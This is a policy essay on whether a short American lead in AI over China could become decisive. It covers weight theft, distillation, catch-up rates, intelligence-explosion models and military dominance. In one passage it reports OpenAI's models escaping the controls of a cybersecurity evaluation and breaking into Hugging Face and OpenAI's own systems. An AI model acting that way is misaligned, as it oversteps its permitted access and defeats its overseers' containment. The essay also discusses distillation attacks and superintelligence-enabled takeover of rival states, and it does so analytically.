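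Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND did the standard early work on this danger, studying in 2023 and 2024 how attackers might steal a model's weights. They sorted defences into five levels, the highest of which would have to withstand the most capable states. They were warning about what could happen, and the public evidence that it has happened is still mostly indirect. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China in April 2026, Mahmood listed espionage among China's routes to American AI. But the formal American accusations that year, a White House memo in April and the agencies' advisory in September, were about distillation. Successful spies have good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of theft from those accusations is only weak evidence that nobody has stolen a frontier model.

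Spies and criminals do steal comparable things. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out its design. The group used Claude throughout the operation. Leading developers' defences have also failed during testing. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into the company Hugging Face. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. They did not steal weights, but an outside attacker with similar skills might have tried to.

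### Why the leader can stay ahead while everyone catches up

Diffusion and a lasting lead sound incompatible, but Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to show that they aren't. A developer spends an amount i on training compute. The price performance of hardware, f_h, determines how many operations b the money buys, and the efficiency of algorithms, f_a, determines the performance p that those operations produce:

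b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Hardware and algorithms improve each year, which has two effects. The access effect is that any fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every developer, including the leader, gets better performance from the same budget. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) describes the same two effects for improvements that let developers train with less data.

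Pilz and colleagues illustrate the result with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company, and finally the individual, and the same order holds for each later capability. By the time the individual reaches a given level, the large investor's models can do much more.

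In practice the leaders also widen the gap by increasing their spending faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret. The gap narrows when better performance stops being useful. Once a model reads handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, for example, a better one adds almost nothing, so the followers catch up. The value of any remaining lead depends on the task. In direct contests such as financial trading, the owner of a slightly better model can take most of the reward. In other areas, attackers may have such an advantage over defenders that a rival's weaker model is still dangerous. Pilz and colleagues worry about biology, where a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

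### How long catching up takes

Suppose that some capability needs a certain amount of training compute today and a rival can afford only a tenth of it. The rival's budget never grows, but better algorithms and data divide the requirement by r every year. The rival can build the system after t years, where

rᵗ = 10, so t = log 10 / log r.

Published estimates of r differ widely. In a 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the requirement fell threefold a year. In a second paper in 2025, Ho and others used Epoch's capability index and estimated a sixfold annual fall. Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), got 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on how he averaged his results.

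| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the rate | Time until the rival catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 25 months |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 15 months |
| 16 times | Scher, median | 10 months |
| 60 times | Scher, weighted average | Under 7 months |

By the time the rival reaches the leader's current capability, the leader will have moved on. If the leader's budget also stays fixed and both benefit equally from new algorithms, the rival stays behind by the time in the table. Faster progress in algorithms shortens this lead, even though it improves the leader's models. A tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of about two years at the slowest of these rates and about half a year at the fastest.

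Falling chip prices would help the rival further if its budget were fixed in dollars instead of operations. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price performance of AI chips doubles about every two years. Together with the threefold rate for algorithms, that would cut the wait from 25 months to 19, if the rival could buy the chips despite export controls.

All of these rates are very uncertain. After a data update, the 95% interval around Ho and colleagues' threefold figure runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, so the rival might wait more than five years or less than seven months. The rates are hard to estimate, according to Epoch AI's post, because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to follow a long trend. The post's author, who worked on some of these estimates, guesses that the true rate is around ten times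 a year, with an 80% interval of two to 50. That implies a wait of 12 months, with a range of seven to 40. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about four times a year, which implies a wait of 20 months.

Scher's method is simple but sensitive to individual models. For each of a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell by between about twofold and almost 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score. One reader objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Scher removed both models and got yearly falls of 44-fold and 16-fold, so that objection mostly fails. A stronger objection is that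 newer models are better tuned to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Scher expects a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 200-fold.

The low and high estimates also measure different things. The threefold rate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in models up to 2023. The main analysis behind the sixfold rate leaves out distilled models. Scher included them because he wanted to know how fast followers catch up, and followers do distil. His figures are therefore the better guide for a rival with access to the leader's outputs, while the lower estimates are better for a rival that has lost that access. Scher's rates already include the gains from distillation, so adding a further bonus for it would count them twice.

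A poorer rival might catch up more slowly than the table implies, for two reasons. First, some improvements save more compute in larger training runs, so a rival with a small budget gains less from them. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older type of model with a modern one cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 in small runs and 26 in runs 30 times larger. Second, the estimates mostly leave out post-training, which now takes a large and growing share of the leaders' compute.

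Chinese developers have still done better than the middle estimates predict. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about half a year later with an estimated 1/86 of the compute. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, closing that gap would have taken almost two years. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially because xAI was notably wasteful with compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4 after about a month with a fifth of the compute, which is too fast for any plausible general rate to explain. But the overall gap is modest, which fits the higher rates better than the lower ones, and copying is probably part of the reason.

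### Why legal thresholds in FLOP go out of date

Some rules for frontier models apply only above a fixed amount of training compute, because regulators can measure compute before anyone knows what a model can do. These rules become less effective as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because developers can reach that capability while staying below the threshold. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a dangerous capability needs that much today. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it will be 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 10²⁵ after two, well below the threshold. If it falls 16-fold a year, it will drop below 10²⁵ in ten months.

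Distillation creates another gap in compute thresholds, because developers and researchers normally count only the compute used to train the smaller model and leave out its teacher's. A distilled model can therefore fall far below the threshold yet have most of the abilities of a model well above it. Legislators could count the teacher's compute too, but a regulator would struggle to determine it if the developer had secretly used a competitor's model.

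To keep covering the same capability, a legislature would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years at the slowest rate and every seven months at the fastest. Each cut would bring in smaller companies and eventually universities. A fixed threshold can still give a government early warning and time to prepare defences, because the developers with the most compute will usually reach new dangers first. Pilz and colleagues recommend such oversight, but claim only that it addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time".

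### What domestic rules could change

Congress can do little about rediscovery. It could ask companies to publish less, but they already keep most of their important methods secret. Stopping universities from publishing would slow the country's own research too. Domestic rules have more effect on the other three routes.

A law could require frontier developers to restrict who can copy model weights, watch for unusual data transfers and let outsiders test their defences. The case for this is strong because a single theft could wipe out a lead overnight. Companies already have reasons to protect their models, but they wouldn't bear all the harm to the country if they failed. Stricter security would slow down researchers, who need constant access to models, and would cost more the closer a company got to RAND's highest security level. It would also make outside scrutiny harder unless the law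 provided for it. But much of the same work would also protect the public, because better isolation would help companies contain their own models, which OpenAI failed to do in July.

**Measures against distillation.** The White House memo of April 2026 accused actors in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and of tricking models into revealing protected information, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The administration promised to help companies identify distillation, build defences and punish offenders. Even Keel News (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and sanction foreign companies that extract features of closed American models. In mid-November Hansen was still urging Congress to pass a law of this kind, the Deterring American AI Model Theft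 Act. She also wanted the government to put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to them.

Technical defences may achieve more than sanctions. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards and claimed in October that distillers could now collect 90% to 99% less data. The side effects were modest, as some customers had to update their software and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. These are the company's own early results. Even if they hold, a 90% cut would leave Alibaba with about 15 million exchanges per quarter, close to the combined total for three companies that Anthropic already considered a serious threat in February. A 99% cut would be a much greater obstacle, leaving 1.5 million.

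Followers also have ways around the filters. Tom's Hardware reports that they buy logs of other people's conversations through legitimate accounts, which a developer can hardly detect. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and events soon supported him. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* recounts that Anthropic accused Alibaba of carrying out the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts from 22 April to 5 June. Much of that traffic came after the White House issued its warning. China has also threatened countermeasures if Washington uses the accusations to hold back the Chinese AI industry.

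Critics add that American companies are poorly placed to complain about distillation, since they trained their own models on other people's books and articles without permission. The charge of hypocrisy is fair and may weaken the companies in court, but it doesn't affect whether a ban would preserve the lead. A more practical difficulty is that distillation is a normal and useful technique, so a broad law could restrict American start-ups that learn from other companies' models, while the Chinese developers it was meant to stop carried on through resellers abroad.

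If the source close to Anthropic is right, completely stopping distillation would at least double the American lead, to more than 18 months. That gain would come from stricter rules, and it would be larger than most of the deregulation in the current debate could plausibly bring. A partial block would gain less, and even a complete one would not make the lead permanent, because competitors could still rediscover the same methods on their own.

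**Limits on open release.** A government could forbid developers to release the weights of models above a certain capability level, or make them wait until testers had checked for serious dangers. Restricting release beforehand is more effective than enforcement afterward, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. But a restriction would also hinder independent researchers, who can examine an open-weight model far more thoroughly than one they can only query, and small companies, which can build on open weights without paying or depending on a frontier developer. Pilz and colleagues mention structured access, which lets outsiders study a model under the developer's control, as a way to preserve some of the research benefit.

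An American limit on open-weight models would currently change little in the race with China. The most capable American models are already closed, and customers who lost American open-weight models would probably turn to Chinese ones, so American companies would lose influence while withholding little from their rivals. A limit would matter more if an American company planned to release the weights of a frontier model, because that one release could give away the whole American lead. As long as Chinese companies release the strongest open-weight models, China's government has the most power to stop capability from spreading this way.

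## Whether automated research could make a small lead decisive

Copying and rediscovery keep leads short, so a developer six months ahead will probably stay about six months ahead unless its progress suddenly speeds up. People who expect the first developer to gain a decisive lead think automated AI research will cause that speedup. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could also design better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

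### From months to generations

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to competition between countries in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Amadori and colleagues find the same reasoning throughout the dominance doctrine. It has four steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the work of AI researchers.
2. Progress accelerates, because it no longer depends on how many human experts a developer can hire or how fast they think.
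3. The first developer to reach this point pulls away from those that still rely on humans, and its better systems widen the gap further.
4. Within months, the leader has systems far beyond human ability, while its nearest rival has systems at roughly human level.

A shortage of chips or electricity could interrupt this, but believers expect AI to ease such shortages too, for example by designing more efficient chips.

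Aschenbrenner was more cautious than politicians are in claiming that a lead of months could be decisive. He wrote that "mere months" could plausibly be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid. His main comparison, with the American victory over Iraq in 1991, involves a lead of one to three years. He also thought the United States could lose, because a rival that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own explosion and overtake the leader if it was less careful.

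AI companies have made similar predictions. Anthropic told investors, in a pitch quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. By mid-2026 no American developer had visibly pulled away from its Chinese rivals.

### Why progress might accelerate or fade

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, study what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Only software could then improve. They define software to include algorithms, training methods, data and the tools built around a model. They count software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI's abilities improve by an equally useful amount.

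Two forces work against each other. Better software gives the developer more automated researchers, who find further improvements sooner. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. Eth and Davidson measure the balance with a number r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Since each doubling also gives the developer twice the research workforce, the time it takes changes by a factor of

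2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, whereas if r is below 1, each takes longer. The table assumes the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 |
| 1.2 | 30, 27, 24, 22, 19 |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8, 5 |

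When r is 3, an infinite series of software doublings would take less than three months in total. Infinite doubling is impossible in practice, and Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software approaches physical limits. Even when r is 0.7 and progress slows over time, software initially improves about thirtyfold in just under a year, which they think is perhaps close to the present yearly rate of progress from software and hardware together.

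The model comes from the economics of growth. If A is the efficiency of software and L is the amount of research labour, the rate of improvement is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, and β is positive because ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour equals compute times efficiency, L = C × A, which gives

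dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Percentage growth now rises with A whenever λ is larger than β. In this simple version r is λ/β, so the condition is the same as before.

These equations treat self-improvement as continuous, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this makes runaway growth look too easy. A developer has to design, train and test each new system, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that, however large the improvement in each generation, capability cannot grow without bound by any fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks it is much more likely that the generation time has a minimum. In that case, growth would speed up for a while, settle into a fast exponential and eventually level off.

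The value of a short lead also depends on the generation time. A six-month head start puts the leader two generations ahead if each generation takes three months, and about 13 ahead if each takes two weeks.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can measure r for fully automated research, because no developer has reached that stage. Researchers instead estimate it from how much efficiency improved as the number of human researchers grew. The best data, which Epoch collected on computer vision, give an r of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

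Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the 1.4 and adjust it five times:

- They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
- They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the first stage of training.
- They cut it to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- They cut it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find new easy gains.
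- They cut it to 1.2, because returns probably worsen as software improves.

Their final range is 0.4 to 3.6. The two authors admit that their adjustments are partly guesswork, and these adjustments affect the answer more than the data do. Without the first adjustment, the same calculation gives about 0.6, which would mean that progress fades. The evidence is therefore too weak to show whether the true value is above or below 1.

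Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after full automation, which they define as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but software progress speeds up only eightfold in their middle case, because of duplicated work and limited compute for experiments. If full automation occurs, they put the chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%. These estimates leave out any pause for safety checks or legal review, so they apply to an unregulated developer.

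### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

An automated researcher can propose thousands of new training methods, but the developer still needs chips to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. If experiments are the main constraint, 900 times as much thinking would mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

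Researchers disagree about how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Davidson and Houlden assume that research input is L^α × C^(1−α), where L is labour and C is compute for experiments. If α is one half, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research input tenfold even with compute fixed. A shortage of chips then slows the loop but never stops it. If labour and compute are more like nuts and bolts, where more of one is useless without more of the other, progress stalls soon after automation. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the results inconclusive.

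AI researchers interviewed for the forecasting project AI 2027 thought they would work only 40% slower with a tenth of their compute, which suggests that careful planning can replace many experiments. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms let experiments run with less compute. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the efficiency of pre-training rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements apparently help only as developers keep adding compute, so a jump in algorithms alone might achieve much less than past trends suggest. The interviews are weaker evidence, since the researchers were guessing about a situation they had not experienced.

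Scarce compute would slow everyone, but it would hurt Chinese developers more. In the growth model above, the speed of progress scales with compute as C^λ. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for λ is 0.6, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would improve at about a quarter of the leader's speed from the same starting point. Export controls could therefore matter more after AI research is automated than before.

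### A six-month lead, worked through

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and both improve at the same pace. The American developer then automates its research and immediately becomes ten times faster. The rival needs another six months to reach the same point, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in five years at the old pace. If automation only doubles its speed, the leader makes one year's worth. In general, if automation speeds up research by a factor of s, a lead of L years grows to s × L years of progress at the old pace by the time the rival automates.

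The rival then automates its own research. If it speeds up just as much, it covers those five years in six months, so the lead in time is still six months. This is true even if r is above 1 and progress keeps accelerating, provided the rival follows the same path half a year later. Automation lengthens the lead only if the rival progresses more slowly, for example because it has fewer chips, or if the leader uses its advantage to interfere.

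Automation alone therefore gives the leader six months in which its systems are several years more advanced than its rival's. That lead is not "insurmountable", and it is decisive only if the leader can turn it into power over the rival within those six months. If progress levels off at a ceiling that both can reach, the gap in ability eventually disappears as well.

The rival can also copy some of the leader's new methods while it is catching up. If it captures a share c of the leader's extra speed, it reaches the threshold sooner, and the gap at that moment is

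s × L ÷ (1 + c(s − 1)).

| Share of the extra speed that the rival copies | Gap after a tenfold speed-up | Gap after a twofold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 12 months |
| A tenth | 2.6 years | 11 months |
| A quarter | 1.5 years | 10 months |
| Half | 11 months | 8 months |

Copying removes most of the advantage in the tenfold case, because a faster leader produces more for rivals to copy. The share of its progress that rivals would actually copy is hard to guess, and could be close to zero if the leader keeps its automated researchers to itself and nobody steals them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect espionage to make any such advantage short-lived.

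The example is also exaggerated because automation arrives in a single day. Developers in both countries already use AI to write code, and a leader that sells its best coding models also helps its competitors' research. If the leader works at ten times the old pace while the rival already works at five times, the rival crosses the threshold after about five weeks, and the gap by then is one year.

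A tenfold speed-up sustained for six months is a demanding assumption. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 20% chance of averaging that pace over a whole year. They think a threefold pace is more likely than not. At that pace, if the rival copied nothing, the leader would make a year and a half of progress at the earlier pace before the rival automated its research.

### How far AI already does AI research

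Most evidence on this comes from the companies themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the figures.

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of how much Claude raises their productivity | About 4 times | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Up about 8 times | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made a better research decision than a human | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic |
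| Share of research compute spent on running AI coding tools, over six months to July 2026 | Up 100 times | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimates of their own gains | 1.4 to 2 times | METR, a research organisation that tests AI models |

None of these figures measures how much faster AI improves. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries, and OpenAI's figure measures its spending on automated coding, not the results. The companies also benefit from appearing close to automating research. METR's survey is independent of the laboratories, but it too relies on people's impressions of their own work.

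Cunningham and colleagues use the figures to estimate whether progress could already sustain its own acceleration without more staff or compute. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. The first is r, which they set to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been growing about threefold a year. The second is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much research effort rises with each extra point on that index, which must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

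They estimate that each point has actually added about 9% to productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. The estimate assumes that productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff reported. They think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

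That conclusion is uncertain because the threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve. Epoch's Anson Ho considers a tenfold yearly rate most likely, which would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below Anthropic's figure. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in METR's survey, each point has added about 4%, which is too little under either assumption about algorithms. The cautious conclusion is still the better one because the fourfold figure is the weakest number in the calculation.

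Even a real acceleration might be limited to some kinds of work. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, but much of that work has limited room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding and then has to wait for progress elsewhere. They also think AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving as fast at messier tasks. A country could then lead by years in mathematics and software but by far less in anything that depends on factories or fieldwork.

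Forecasts of automated AI research differ widely. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't strictly conflict with the others, because an AI could build its successor without making progress three times faster.

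### What this means for the timing of laws

If the loop is strong, the rules already in force when it starts matter most. In the tenfold example, a legislature that needs six months to pass a bill would finish after five years' worth of progress. Thresholds based on training compute would go out of date faster than they do now. Eth and Davidson argue that governments would need to follow a company's research and test its internal systems before any public release. Ord lists stronger options, including limits on how much capability may rise each month, compulsory pauses when it reaches set levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

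A strong loop also makes delays matter more. If a rule delays the leader by three months just before the threshold, the gap in the tenfold example falls from five years to two and a half. If it delays the leader by more than six months, the rival reaches the threshold first. This is the best argument that domestic rules could lose the race, but it applies only to rules that slow research. Rules that make companies protect their models from theft would help preserve the lead. Aschenbrenner himself wanted the United States to use part of its lead for safety, perhaps by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, which would use up all of a six-month lead.

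If automating AI research creates only a weak feedback loop, a lead of months would not decide which country dominates. For example, if automation doubled the pace of research, a country with a six-month lead would be at most a year ahead, measured at the old pace, when its rival automated. A law that delayed the leader by three months would reduce that gap to six months. The loss could still matter commercially, but legislators could wait for evidence and correct their mistakes.

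Since nobody knows which case is true, the least burdensome useful law would require companies to report on their research. Ord suggests that they disclose their generation times. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how fast algorithms improve inside the companies, how the companies divide their research spending between staff and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Reporting this would barely slow a developer down. A government could learn from the reports that progress was accelerating, but not how far the acceleration would go. Ord points out that even monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% do not prove a runaway explosion.

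## Whether a technical lead becomes dominance over other states

If automated research sped up AI progress tenfold, a six-month lead could briefly leave one country's AI systems several years more advanced than its rival's. But those systems would run on a company's computers, so to dominate other states, the country's government would need to take control of the systems. It would also need to use them to gain weapons, wealth or better strategy before rivals reacted, overcome nuclear deterrence, and keep the systems under human control throughout.

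### From the company to the government

A government has strong powers to take over a private AI project, because the company's data centres, staff and bank accounts are subject to its laws. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses a version of such a programme in which the government would invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that presidents have used to make companies put government orders first. Gentler methods might be enough, since a developer also wants government contracts, electricity permits and protection from foreign spies.

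Priority for government orders does not give the government possession of a model, though, and American presidents cannot simply seize what they need. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without a law from Congress, even in wartime. Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than the law. Officials would have to learn that the system existed, understand what it could do and keep the engineers who knew how to run it, who could resign. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, it punished the company but gained no control of its models. China's government would probably find it easier to take control of a model because it has the power to direct companies.

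State control of a superintelligence could also mean control by very few people. Aschenbrenner warned in *Situational Awareness* that a ruler with an army and police force of obedient robots would no longer need to fear coups or revolts. He was thinking mainly of China, but Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. A legislature could reduce this danger by deciding in advance who may order the system's use and who must approve it. With enough warning, most governments could probably gain control of a domestic developer, but six months is a short time to do so without preparation.

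### Turning AI into military power

Speaking for RAND, Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked American senators to imagine a company with the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. RAND groups the dangers under five headings, two of which could also be routes to dominance. The first is a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a sudden and decisive advantage, such as a "splendid first cyber strike" that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with its own cyberattack. The second is a broad shift in the sources of national power. The other three are amateurs who can build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and general instability. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk by Mitre, records his warning that progress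 on one problem may undermine progress on another. For example, a hurried search for a wonder weapon could make rivals more likely to attack.

In the boldest account of how such weapons would arise, Aschenbrenner predicts that billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that armies without superintelligence would be "hopelessly outclassed". His evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks.

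The war does show that better technology can defeat a large army, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But the coalition fought with weapons that its members had spent many years designing, testing and manufacturing, and it took months to move them to the Gulf. A laboratory with only the designs would not have won. RAND (2026) treats the race to develop AGI and the race to turn AI into military power as separate contests for a similar reason.

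How much a government could do with a short lead therefore depends on what it needs besides the AI. The times below are rough judgements that assume the AI is already very capable.

| Use of the AI | What else it needs | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | A way into the target's networks | Hours to months |
| Persuasion and propaganda | Access to an audience | Days to months |
| Planning and intelligence analysis | Good data, and officials who trust the advice | Days to months |
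| Large numbers of drones or missiles | Tests, factories, materials and trained units | Years |
| A national missile defence | The same, plus realistic trials against decoys | Years |
| A network that tracks submarines | Sensors across the oceans | Years |
| A much larger economy | Robots, mines, power stations and factories | Years to decades |

Hacking has the best chance of producing a sudden advantage. A developer can make thousands of copies of a skilled automated hacker and attack thousands of targets at once, without building a factory. Aschenbrenner thinks this alone might shut down a weaker military. But governments can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks and repair much of the damage once they find it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that even states with strong hacking forces have rarely done severe, targeted damage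 with cyberattacks, including in wartime. This record is weak evidence about what a superintelligent attacker could do, but it shows how far hacking would have to improve before it could disarm a major power. A smaller attack might still delay a rival's AI programme by months, which would lengthen the lead.

Persuasion needs even less equipment. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. A government with such systems could try to divide an alliance or turn a population against its leaders. But persuading people in an experiment is far easier than persuading a rival government to surrender its independence. A state such as China can also keep foreign messages from reaching most of its people.

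Building better weapons takes longer than designing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view, based on the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, that military strength still depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. Robots are improving more slowly than software, so a superintelligence might design an excellent drone long before its owner could build a million of them. Rendall and colleagues report a similar objection from sceptics, who say that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Aschenbrenner expects robots to remove this limit by building factories that produce more robots. They might, but people would have to build the first robots with ordinary labour, and a short lead could run out in that time.

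### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Aschenbrenner also predicts that an automated economy could grow by tens of percent a year, so that within a decade the leading countries would far surpass those left behind. The arithmetic supports him if the others stand still. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. Suppose that its economy grows at a yearly rate g while the rest of the world grows at 3%. To equal all other countries combined, it must triple in size relative to them, which takes

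t = log 3 ÷ log((1 + g) ÷ 1.03) years.

To become ten times as large as all of them combined, it must grow thirtyfold relative to them.

| Yearly growth of the leader | Years to equal the rest of the world | Years to become ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 | 52 |
| 20% | 7 | 22 |
| 30% | 5 | 15 |
| 50% | 3 | 9 |

The assumption that nobody else automates for years is weak. If another country begins the same 30% growth six months later, the leader gains only about 12% on it in those six months, and the ratio then stays constant. The gap would widen if growth kept accelerating, but even then the leader would need either a long monopoly or a way to stop others from copying it to dominate them.

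Economic dominance therefore depends more on how long a lead lasts than on how advanced the leader's AI is. Physical limits also matter, because an economy growing at 30% a year doubles in about two years and eight months, and its power stations, mines and factories would have to expand almost as quickly unless most of the growth came from things like software. The leader would also depend on imports, such as advanced chips from Taiwan, just when other countries had most reason to withhold them.

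### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can retaliate if a stronger one attacks it. To prevent this, the attacker would have to destroy nearly all the weapons first or intercept those that survived. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make this possible. Better sensors and analysis could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones could disable them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

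The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that AGI would not make possible a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. Both tasks are extremely complex, and nobody can test either one in full on a real enemy. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead.

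A simple calculation shows how difficult a disarming strike would be. Suppose a country has n hidden launchers and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability p. The chance that none survives is pⁿ. With 100 launchers, the results are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
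| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker would take a one-in-ten risk of nuclear retaliation, and its leaders would have to trust that figure without having tried the plan. The outcomes would also not be independent. A breakthrough in sensing might reveal every launcher at once, while a single unnoticed type of decoy might protect dozens.

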